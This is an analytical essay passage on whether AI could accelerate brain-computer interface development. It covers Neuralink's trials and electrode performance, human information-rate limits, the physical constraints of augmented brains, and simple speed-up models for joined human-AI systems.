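Another 34 months passed before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. Dent (2026) reported the decision in November 2026 in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. The trial, named LINK, is for people paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

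The FDA has allowed Neuralink to run a trial but has not approved the implant, as Silverman (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or when the trial would end. Doctors will follow participants for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's news summary *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If recruitment took a year and the FDA wanted the full follow-up for everyone, the data would be complete in late 2029, almost six years after the first operation, though the FDA may accept earlier results.

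A few weeks after Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had his operation, some of the threads slid out of his brain, and the engineers had to change their algorithms to give him back control of his cursor, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Only 10% to 15% of his electrodes still worked. In the second patient, who had surgery about six months later, about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink later reported a better signal in 18 of the 20 people who received implants after Arbaugh, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

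Engineers could repair the software without touching the patient. But to find out whether they had fixed the threads, they had to implant them in another brain and wait several weeks to see if they stayed in place.

### Which steps AI can shorten

The decoder is the software that turns brain signals into commands. In the table, "side by side" means tasks that a company could do at the same time if it had enough staff, money and volunteers.

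| Step | What faster thinking shortens | What can run side by side | What takes its own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nearly all of it | Many designs | Very little |
| Fabrication | Planning the process, finding faults | Several production lines | Making and testing each batch |
| Animal tests | Choosing tests, analysing results | Many animals | Healing and months of recording |
| Human surgery | Planning the operation | Many hospitals | Recovery, and pauses after the first few patients |
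| Recording and adaptation | Improving the decoder | Many participants | Changes in the tissue, practice by the user |
| Failure analysis | Nearly all of it | Rival explanations | Waiting for the failure to appear |
| Redesign | Nearly all of it | Several fixes | New tests of whatever changed |

AI has already improved the decoder. In October 2026, Neuralink described software it had trained on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings. Decoders built on it kept working for weeks without recalibration, and one user set a company record for cursor control. In one experiment, engineers moved a model from the ninth participant to the second and kept 99% of its weights (the numbers set during training) frozen. The model still did better than the second participant's own decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*.

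Users are also spending less time on calibration. Participants in BrainGate, a long-running academic trial, calibrated a typing decoder with as few as 30 sentences, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

None of these gains required another operation. Better decoders get more out of existing implants, much as better algorithms get more out of a fixed stock of chips. AI could iterate on decoders quickly. Neuralink's engineers recently spent 72 hours with one participant in its speech trial, building new features as they went.

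The inner loop has a limit, though, because software can't decode activity that the electrodes don't pick up. In a January 2026 preprint on the motor cortex, Neuralink researchers found that estimates of the number of independent patterns in its activity kept rising as they recorded more neurons. If that is true of other brain areas, engineers can't predict from a thousand channels what a hundred thousand would carry, and would have to implant more to find out.

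A company can get such data sooner by recording from more participants. Neuralink collected fifty thousand hours, the equivalent of 5.7 years of continuous recording, in less than three years from a few dozen people at most. Arbaugh alone recorded more than 9,000 hours, or about nine hours a day since his operation. Surgeons can also work in parallel. Seven people received Neuralink implants at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

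Implant production could also expand, though slowly. The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients* reports that the head of a rival company took Musk's promise of high-volume production for 2026 to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. A director of Blackrock Neurotech, which also makes brain implants, said that tens of thousands would require validated processes. AI could help plan a production line, but validating the line requires running it and testing the implants it makes.

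Recruiting more participants speeds up only some safety tests. In January 2026, Neuralink said that none of its 21 participants had suffered a serious side effect from the device. If a problem has not occurred in n people, its rate could be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% limit), which for 21 people is roughly one in seven. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 people without a single case. A company could recruit them all at once, but it would still have to wait until the second year to see a problem that starts then.

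Doctors also deliberately test implants in stages. Coherence Neuro, which has money from OpenAI's start-up fund, is developing an implant to detect and treat brain tumours. It first placed the device in three people for about 30 minutes during operations they already needed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026). Next it will test the device in a group of seven, and then run a trial in which the implant stays in. Treating everyone at once would be quicker, but it would expose all of them to any fault. AI could remove some of the pauses between stages only if its predictions became reliable enough for doctors and regulators to act on them.

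### What the devices can do in late 2026

Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people by late November, up from 12 in September 2025. In July 2024, Musk had forecast about a thousand by 2026. By mid-2025, Blackrock Neurotech had implanted devices in far more people than Neuralink, according to Neurotech Reports (2025).

Other devices have fewer channels than the N1's 1,024. BrainGate's array has 100 electrodes, and Synchron's device has 16, which doctors slide into a blood vessel next to the motor cortex to avoid opening the skull.

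Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. The user selects highlighted squares on a grid of n squares, and

bits per second = log₂(n − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

On a grid of 1,000 squares, each correct selection is worth about 10 bits, so Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second equals a little more than one correct selection per second. This is the best result from an implant, and it is slightly above the 8 to 10 bits per second that, by Neuralink's figures, people without disabilities average with an ordinary mouse.

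One BrainGate participant typed 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, that is 110 characters per minute, up from 90 with the same group's earlier system, which decoded imagined handwriting. Some Neuralink users have reached 40 words per minute by assigning ten letters to ten imagined fingers.

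Decoding attempted speech is faster. In a 2023 study, a woman with ALS communicated at 62 words per minute (Stanford University, *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*). According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink is aiming for 140 in its speech trial, which is close to the speed of ordinary conversation.

The highest figure comes from Paradromics, which claims in *Clinical Study* more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11. These figures describe how much information the device can carry. Paradromics measured them over ten months after implantation by decoding sounds played to sheep, so they don't show that a person could send 200 bits per second.

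All of these devices restore a lost ability or aim to. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another such device, a Science Corp implant that restores some vision to blind people, can now go on sale in Europe. No trial has shown that any brain interface makes a healthy person think better. Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancement after the technology has proved consistently safe in patients, according to Contrary Research, which analyses private companies. According to the essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, the ethical reason for starting with patients is that going without an interface can be a kind of imprisonment for someone who is mentally intact but cannot speak or move.

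Merge Labs is trying a different method, decoding brain activity with ultrasound. It has raised $252 million for this, and OpenAI plans to work with it on scientific models. Merge has not announced which medical or commercial products it will offer, according to Infobae. Two of its founders come from a non-profit that has tested ultrasound in patients with brain injuries and detected signals related to hearing.

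Its rival Bridge Neurotech will license existing chips from the ultrasound company Butterfly Network (Constantin 2026, *'The pieces are finally in place'*), so it can skip part of the design and fabrication work. Both companies have to deal with a slow signal, because blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neurons.

Other researchers record from outside the head without ultrasound. Meta trained a system to decode typing from about 22,000 sentences by nine volunteers, each of whom spent ten hours in a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields. No one needed surgery, so the main limit was the number of hours recorded. Conduit, a start-up, is also collecting large amounts of data from outside the head, with the aim of turning thoughts into text. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026), who had just joined Conduit, predicted that within a couple of years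 people would mainly use their thoughts to talk to AI, though she called her scenarios optimistic. If she is right, this kind of interface would improve at closer to the pace of software.

### The pace so far

The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Microscopes that record images of neurons lighting up in animals have since far exceeded that trend, but they generally need genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull.

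Progress in people has been close to the old trend. The FDA approved BrainGate's first human trial, which used a 100-electrode array, in 2004, according to the Bengali science magazine Bigganchinta. Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 electrodes in 2024, so the electrode count doubled about every six years. Cursor control has improved at a similar rate, from 3.7 bits per second in a 2017 Stanford study to 11.32 in 2026, doubling about every five and a half years. These rates are only a rough guide to the pace, since each compares just two points and electrodes are not the same as neurons.

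Musk expected much faster progress. In 2024, he forecast 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Getting from 11.32 to a million bits per second takes more than 16 doublings, or about 90 years at the pace since 2017. Meeting the five-year date would now require a doubling every two months.

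Plans for the number of electrodes have slipped as well. Neuralink's reported roadmap had more than 3,000 channels by 2026 and more than 25,000 by 2028, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, a newsletter and so a weak source for company plans. McGill also notes that Neuralink had already described an array with 3,072 electrodes in 2019. Seven years later, patients still have 1,024, so designing more electrodes evidently wasn't the hard part.

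Some of the delay may come from waiting for regulatory approval. In 2026, Clubic reported Musk's claim that Blindsight, Neuralink's implant for blind people, was ready and needed only that approval. Nobody had received the device by then, though Musk had promised a first human operation by the end of 2025.

### The case for a large speed-up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in a 2024 essay that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues more broadly that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. According to the paper, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows about 25-fold a year. If AI's contribution to research matched that of all human researchers and kept growing at that rate,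 the combined effort would rise about 13-fold in the following year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Their footnote on the Covid vaccines shows how institutions can add to the delay. The FDA held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice. A government could shorten such waits by changing the rules, but not the time people need to heal.

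Developing brain interfaces is more like developing drugs than doing mathematics, but it has some advantages over drug development. A drug with a small benefit needs a large trial to distinguish its effect from chance, whereas it is obvious almost at once when an interface works. One Neuralink user passed 10 bits per second in his first week. Companies can also improve the decoder after surgery. These are good reasons to expect short trials of whether a device works, but not of whether it is safe.

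Amodei's forecast implies a tenfold speedup for biology in general. For an interface programme to match that, the incompressible share s would have to be no more than 0.1, even if AI did everything else instantly. If AI made the rest only ten times as fast, s would have to be zero.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern explores the same limit in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, using a thought experiment from a Japanese cartoon. Two people enter a room where a year passes for every day outside, so they can think 365 times as fast as everyone else. They can write a lot of software and read everything about rats, but user tests and drug trials on patients still have to happen outside. Gwern concludes that the room would be surprisingly useless, partly because its occupants can't contact anyone or order a missing part.

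Fast AI could communicate with the outside world and switch to another project while it waited for a result. It could therefore run many brain interface projects at once, but each would still have to wait for results from its patients.

Gwern also considers putting the experiment, rather than the scientist, in the room. Researchers could then watch wine, products or monkeys age a year in a day. This is what interface companies would need most. Engineers can already make devices age faster by soaking them in hot salt water, but they can't do that with a living brain.

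Some people who discuss ways to raise human intelligence suggest leaving the problem to advanced AI, which might do the research much faster and find better methods. Others reply that the work probably doesn't need AI, so people should start now, and that humans will still have to do much of the research. The first group answers that AI would make the work faster but not easier, and that the next few years will show whether AI-assisted science is effective.

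Long-term follow-up most needs an early start, because AI can't shorten it later. But following one device may teach us little about its successor. Two years of safety data on a device with 64 threads would only partly show how safe one with 1,600 is.

### How many years a programme would take

Suppose a programme would take N years at today's pace. If AI makes everything except the incompressible share k times as fast, it takes

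years = N × (s + (1 − s)/k)

Jed McCaleb's guess of 15 years is a convenient value for N. The values of s and k are illustrative because nobody has measured either for brain interfaces.

| Incompressible share (s) | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0 years | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.35 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

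Once k reaches 10, the result depends mostly on s. At s = 0.5, raising the speedup k from 10 to 100 saves about eight months, while lowering s to 0.2 with k still at 10 saves four years.

It helps to break s down. Let f be the years of unavoidable waiting in one generation of the device, and g the number of generations that have to follow one another. Then s = g × f / N. Suppose each generation needs six months in animals, six months in a small first group of people, and a year in a larger trial, so f = 2. With N at 15, one generation gives s = 0.13 and four give 0.53. At k = 10, the whole programme takes 1.5 + 0.9 × g × f years:

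- 3.3 years with one generation
- 6.9 years with three
- 8.7 years with four

If the larger trial needed two years of follow-up, as LINK reportedly does, f would be 3 and each generation would add 2.7 years instead of 1.8.

One generation is probably too few. Today's implants mostly read from the brain areas that control movement and speech, in people who have lost those abilities. An interface that joined a healthy person and AI into one system would probably need more channels, access to other areas, and a way to write signals into the brain. Each of these can fail in a different way. Testing on healthy volunteers would also justify more caution than testing on patients, which would make f longer.

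AI might reduce g, which would matter more than a higher k. Better designs would fail less often, and companies could test several at once. If three generations would each have settled a choice between two options, companies could instead test all eight combinations in one round. That would take eight groups of volunteers and would work only for choices engineers had thought of in advance. A problem like the one with Arbaugh's threads, which appears only after surgery, would still require another round.

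Better evidence could narrow the range for s. The first Neuralink patients have now had their implants for two to three years. If nearly all serious problems appear within the first few months, regulators would have reason to accept shorter follow-up. LINK will also show how much of the 24 months the FDA wants to see before deciding on approval.

g also depends on how regulators treat changes to a device. In June 2026, Neuralink's surgeons for the first time pushed the threads straight through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and left it in place. This happened within the company's existing trials, which suggests that some redesigns don't require starting again. If a device with ten times as many electrodes could also rely on earlier safety data, g would fall. If every new version needed its own animal tests and pivotal trial, g could be even higher than 0.5.

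Wearable devices offer the best chance of a small s, since they require no surgery or healing. It isn't known whether signals recorded through the skull are good enough for anything beyond typing by thought.

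## What nerve speed, skull volume and wiring allow an augmented brain to do

Even with a brain interface that was safe, never wore out and had as many channels as anyone could use, a person would still think with a biological brain. Its signals are slow, it has to fit inside a skull, and it runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb.

### Speed, size and power

Neurons communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along fibres called axons. The fastest human axons carry spikes at up to about 120 metres per second, and many of those inside the brain are more than ten times slower. At top speed, a spike would cross 15 centimetres of brain in 1.25 milliseconds. Electronic signals travel at around 100 million metres per second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020), so they could cover 125 kilometres in the same time. Parts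 of an AI system in cities that far apart could therefore exchange signals as quickly as opposite ends of a brain.

*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) puts the gap in processing speed at up to eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That figure relies on a value for the speed of light that is a hundred times too high, so the gap is about six orders of magnitude.

Most neurons peak at around 200 spikes per second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles per second. This comparison overstates the chip's advantage because the brain does far more things at once, so *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) considers "clock speed" a poor description of the brain. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second. The brain does a lot of processing in total, but it carries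 out any single chain of steps slowly.

An adult brain contains about 86 billion neurons joined by between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, according to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026). The skull has no room for many more neurons, and extra neurons would need extra wiring. White matter, which consists of long-range axons, takes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, according to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. An AI company, by contrast, can get more thinking by installing more chips and copying its model onto them, and every copy starts with everything the original learned.

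The brain runs on about 20 watts. By the calculation in *Does a label survive the loop?*, physics would allow that much power at body temperature to rewrite up to 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second, or 78 billion for every neuron. Living tissue uses far more energy per bit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies in which each bit of visual information took about 5 × 10^-14 joules, roughly 17 million times the physical minimum. Neurons that fired more often would use more energy and produce more heat, which the blood would have to carry away. At ten times its current power, the brain would use 200 watts, about twice what the whole body uses at rest.

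Evolution faced tighter energy limits than engineers do. Benson-Tilsen points out that people now have plentiful food, electric power and mechanical cooling, so a brain that used more energy would no longer be much of a disadvantage. These resources might make a somewhat faster brain possible, but nobody has shown how to use them for this. Computers are much less efficient than brains, but AI companies can buy more electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

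### Ten bits per second

Musk and Shulman disagree about whether people have much more information to send than they can already convey with their fingers and voices. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If they are right, a faster interface would let people send little more than they do now.

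The method dates from the 1950s, when the psychologist William Hick timed people as they responded to one of several signals. He found that their reaction time rose in line with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies a constant rate of information, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, applied the method to many more activities. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard.

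An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when the letters are random. Competitions provide other examples:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters at about 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
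| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why human output is slow. People who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded spend about as long studying it as moving it, although studying takes little movement. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that information gets into the brain through perception at about the same rate as it comes out, so neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck.

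Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about 100 million times as much information as people use. They base this on cones, the light-detecting cells in the eye. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion.

Nobody knows why a whole person transmits only about 10 bits per second. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain it, because a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about that much by firing a few times per second. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions. Deliberate thought also seems to handle one thing at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. If the brain already has far more neurons than its pace of decisions requires, adding more may not raise that pace. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory,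 told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get past the limit, though he also said that nobody knows its cause.

By the conversion for typing, the 40 words per minute that some Neuralink users have reached equal about 3 bits per second, and the company's goal of 140 equals about 12. The estimate suggests that a device that met this goal would already carry about as much as its user could deliberately send. Zheng and Meister call the belief that people have far more to express the "Musk illusion", and they predict that Musk could do as well with a telephone as with an implant.

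### How firm the figure is

Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second is a round number. The rates they list range from about 5 bits per second for simple choices to 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They consider the speech figure too high because it does not account for much of the redundancy in language. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates a lower capacity, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the process that selects what reaches conscious thought.

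Estimates of how much information the senses deliver vary even more. For the optic nerve, *The restless brain* gives about a million bits per second, and Zheng and Meister give at most 100 million. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports 10 million for the human retina, a figure researchers scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. The lowest of these is still 20,000 times the highest estimate for any task on Zheng and Meister's list.

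Other critics object to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, which promotes high-bandwidth implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, from 14 joint groups with 10 possible positions each, measured 10 times per second. The true figure must be lower, because this calculation treats each position as independent of the last, although a walker's knee position is easy to predict from where it was a tenth of a second earlier. Fast control of the body would also be more useful for operating a robot than for thinking alongside AI.

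A third possibility is that people absorb a lot without noticing. Against this, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly to the stripes, they learned only about two bits, because the adaptation only narrowed the range of line angles from 180 degrees to about 40.

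A more serious difficulty is that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) accepts that the brain might contain a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, of unknown size. Jiang doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, partly because mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their rhythms stayed at similar frequencies. Thick, fast axons may have made up for the longer distances, and muscles kept roughly the same pace. Jiang infers that thought evolved to run at the speed of a body. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the inner stream.

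A device with many channels could also pick up information that the user never chose to send, such as signs of attention, fatigue or a word the user considered and rejected. AI might use these signals to predict what the user wants, and could then receive much more than 10 bits per second about the user. But Jiang argues that users would still have to select and confirm whatever counts as their own statement, which they can do only as fast as they can make choices.

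### Why a screen is hard to beat

People already have a fast way to get information into their brains. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain, and that the visual cortex is good at taking in words. To load knowledge faster than reading does, an interface would have to fit it in among the thoughts, beliefs and skills the person already has. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to halt AI development, say that scientists are still far from working out the "data format" of thought, belief and experience.

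The numbers fit the first part of this argument. Reading supplies at most about 45 bits per second, while the optic nerve can carry a million or more. Reading leaves over 99.99% of the optic nerve's capacity unused, so a second connection of the same kind wouldn't help someone learn faster.

Zheng and Meister similarly argue that a device for blind people needs a very fast connection to send raw video, while one that describes the scene aloud needs only a few bits per second. They added that everyone with an eye implant was still legally blind, but Science Corp's implant has since restored some vision, which weakens that example. An eye implant can use the visual system's existing wiring, whereas to write a belief into the brain, engineers would need to know which synapses to change, and how.

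If augmentation could put information into the brain faster, the benefit might be large. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold at most 50 terabytes, whereas a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. That suggests the brain has plenty of storage but fills it slowly. However, the brain may store information very inefficiently, so it may need some of the apparent spare room.

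Physical skills would be particularly hard to load into a brain. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and years of practice, so Jiang argues that copying it into someone else would not make them a pianist. Stimulation might still help people learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts into the brain.

Shulman worries that partial knowledge of the brain, gained through work on emulation, might help AI first. The same worry applies to research into the brain's formats. If Anyone Builds It raises it too, and compares merging to trying to build a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Engineers could in principle build a horse as fast as a racing car, but they would have built the racing car long before.

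### What an interface speeds up

A person working with AI for an hour might spend 15 minutes typing, 15 reading the answers and 30 thinking. A perfect output device would remove the typing and cut the hour to 45 minutes. If engineers also learned to write the answers into the brain in its own formats, the reading would disappear and the person would finish in 30 minutes, twice as fast as before. By Amdahl's law, no interface could speed up this work further, because the 30 minutes of thinking depend on the speed and size of the brain.

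The person might use the time saved to direct more AI systems at once. But as *If Anyone Builds It* argues, someone who controls ten computers by thought does little to catch up with an AI that controls a million and works ten thousand times faster. To change that, engineers would have to improve the brain itself.

### A million artificial connections

Several proposals try to do that. One, which Benson-Tilsen calls prosthetic connectivity, would connect parts of the brain to one another. Surgeons would place millions of electrodes that can both record from and stimulate neurons in several areas, and wires or optical fibres would carry signals between them. Neurons already adapt to one another, so those at both ends could learn to use the link. Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect much from connecting brains to computers, because programmers don't know what a computer should do to neural signals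 to make them useful for thought.

The long axons of white matter take up a great deal of space and energy, which suggests that fast communication between distant brain areas is important for intelligence. Benson-Tilsen roughly guesses that wires or fibres would use about as much energy as axons while being faster, carrying more information and taking up less space.

The main obstacle is the number of connections an implant can provide. Today's implants provide fewer than 10,000, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million would take about ten doublings, or 60 years at the pace since 2004. The million figure is a guess, and a million new links would equal only half a percent of the roughly 200 million axons that join the two halves of the brain.

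Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Losing a few thousand neurons out of 86 billion may not matter much, but the damage would grow with the number of electrodes, and it would fall on the areas that engineers most wanted to connect. Electrodes also would not reproduce the signals that receiving neurons often send back across synapses, which may be important for learning.

Faster wires alone would probably not speed up thought very much, because the neurons at each end would take as long to respond as they do now. If signals in transit took up a third of the time in a chain of thought, instant wires would make the chain 1.5 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from linking areas that have little direct contact, and nobody has tested whether that would make a healthy person think better.

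### Linking several brains

Engineers could also connect two people's brains. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need about a hundredth as many connections as prosthetic connectivity, so many thousands of electrodes in each could be enough. The link would be quicker than speech and might carry ideas that are hard to put into words. He isn't sure it would make people much better at the hardest philosophical problems.

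*Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a forum post from 2026, is more optimistic. It proposes training software in three steps:

1. The software learns how each person's brain responds to sights, sounds and touch, using a virtual-reality headset and a suit that stimulates the skin.
2. It learns to predict what each person will say or write a few seconds later.
3. It translates between the two brains at low strength while the pair talk, so that speech can correct its mistakes.

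The author expects the pair to communicate much better than by speech after about four months, and thinks that in the best tenth of cases they might be more like one mind than two after a year. Given good enough hardware, the author puts the chance of success at about 55%. The author also estimates a 30% chance, roughly, that a linked group of ten could carry out a "pivotal act", an action big enough to change how the arrival of powerful AI turns out.

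These are one author's guesses, and they assume hardware with about a million times the resolution of a 256-electrode implant. If that meant a million times as many electrodes, there would be 256 million, more than the number of axons between the halves of one brain. A reader also objected to the evidence for reading thoughts before people speak them. The 68% accuracy in the cited study came from predicting which of ten short phrases a volunteer would speak, which is much easier than reading any new sentence. The author agreed that the accuracy was terrible but expected higher resolution to fix it. The link might also cause hallucinations or psychosis, and the author is only about 75% confident that precautions would prevent the immediate effects.

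Even if all this worked, the members of the group would still think at the speed of neurons. The group's advantage would come from having more brains, and a company can copy an AI far faster than it can recruit people, operate on them and train them for months.

### Adding neural tissue

The most direct way to enlarge the thinking part of the brain is to add neurons. Benson-Tilsen describes transplanting more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into a person's brain. This would increase the number of neurons by only about 0.1%, though they might have a larger effect if placed where they were most useful. Researchers don't yet know how to grow high-quality neurons in the lab, and the surgery would be risky. Some evidence suggests that human brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, can integrate into the brains of mice.

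Neural tissue kept outside the body would avoid the skull's limit on volume, but it would need an interface with enough connections to make it part of the person's thinking.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares added brain tissue with machines in a simple model. The model adds the machine's capacity to the natural brain's, so the total can grow as long as engineers improve the machine. But Kitamura assumes that a decision is authentically the person's own only if the brain does the steps that settle it. The information passing between brain and machine also can't exceed what the natural brain can process, so the person's share in decisions is limited however good the machine becomes. Added tissue raises that limit because Kitamura counts it as part of the brain.

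Kitamura then assumes that tissue can grow without limit and that more tissue puts the person's identity at greater risk. The first assumption is very generous. Living tissue needs oxygen and cooling, and its neurons would be as slow as any others. Zheng and Meister's puzzle also suggests that the number of neurons may not limit the pace of thought. In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially, so doubling a person's capacity would delay the point at which AI overtakes them by only one AI doubling time.

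### How much of the ceiling is measured

Some AI safety researchers guess that the limit of enhanced biological intelligence is far lower than that of AI on silicon chips, because neurons would still be slow and limited in number. If they are right, augmentation could help temporarily, but augmented humans could not match AI permanently.

This judgement relies on how fast axons conduct, how often neurons fire and roughly how many neurons there are, all of which scientists have measured fairly well. The rate of 10 bits per second comes from measurements of particular tasks, and extending it to all thought is an inference. The figure of a million connections, the odds for linked brains and the assumption of unlimited tissue are guesses.

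The physical numbers don't show how good a slow brain's ideas can be. People differ enormously in problem-solving although their neurons run at similar speeds and their brains are similar in size. Benson-Tilsen hopes to create many people seven standard deviations above average, whose neurons would be no faster than anyone else's. By his figures, one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. The limit for silicon is also a guess, because nobody has built anything close to it.

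Electronic signals are about a million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, and AI companies can keep adding hardware. Even if the biological estimates were wrong by a factor of a hundred, AI would probably still surpass augmented brains in the long run. The estimates matter much more in the early years of takeoff, when AI is only slightly better than people and a modest improvement in human thinking could close the gap.

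## What the human part adds to a joined human-AI system

Whenever a company released a better model, merged humans and AI systems working without people would both get it. A merged human would therefore stay relevant only if the human half contributed something the AI lacked and if that contribution was worth the time it took.

### The cost of one slow step

Amdahl's law applies to slow thought as it does to slow healing. Here, h replaces the incompressible share s in the formula. It is the share of a job, measured at human speed, that has to pass through a person's mind, and k is how many times faster than a person the AI does the rest. If h is 1%, the joined system is at most 100 times as fast as a person working alone, while AI that does the whole job has no such cap.

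| Share that passes through a person | AI 30 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Unlimited AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 29 | 500 | 1,000 |
| None | 30 | 1,000 | no cap |

People can do only a small share of the work in very fast research. To make a project 30 times as fast, a company has to give AI at least 97% of the work, even if the AI does its part instantly. If the AI is only 60 times as fast as a person, it has to do over 98%. The eightfold initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden chose as their median would leave people at most an eighth of the work.

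The cap is looser than it first appears, because only the steps that everything else waits for count towards h. Ten people can check ten parts of a design at once, and the AI can start another job while they think. But some decisions have to be made one after another, and adding people doesn't shorten those.

A brain interface would reduce h by removing the time a person spends reading and typing. If reading and typing take half of the person's time, as in the earlier example of an hour's work with AI, a perfect interface would cut h from 1% to 0.5% and raise the cap from 100 to 200.

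Speed isn't everything, since a person might make the result better. Suppose human judgement makes the result q times as valuable, and suppose that doubling a result's value is worth as much as getting it in half the time. The joined system then outperforms AI alone only if

q > 1 + h × (k − 1)

With h at 1%, the person has to make the result 1.29 times as valuable when the AI is 30 times as fast, and 11 times as valuable when it is 1,000 times as fast. A perfect interface would halve h, which would lower the 11 to 6. Halving the AI's speed would have the same effect, so the interface would extend the relevance window by roughly the time the AI takes to double its speed.

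### From human to cyborg to AI

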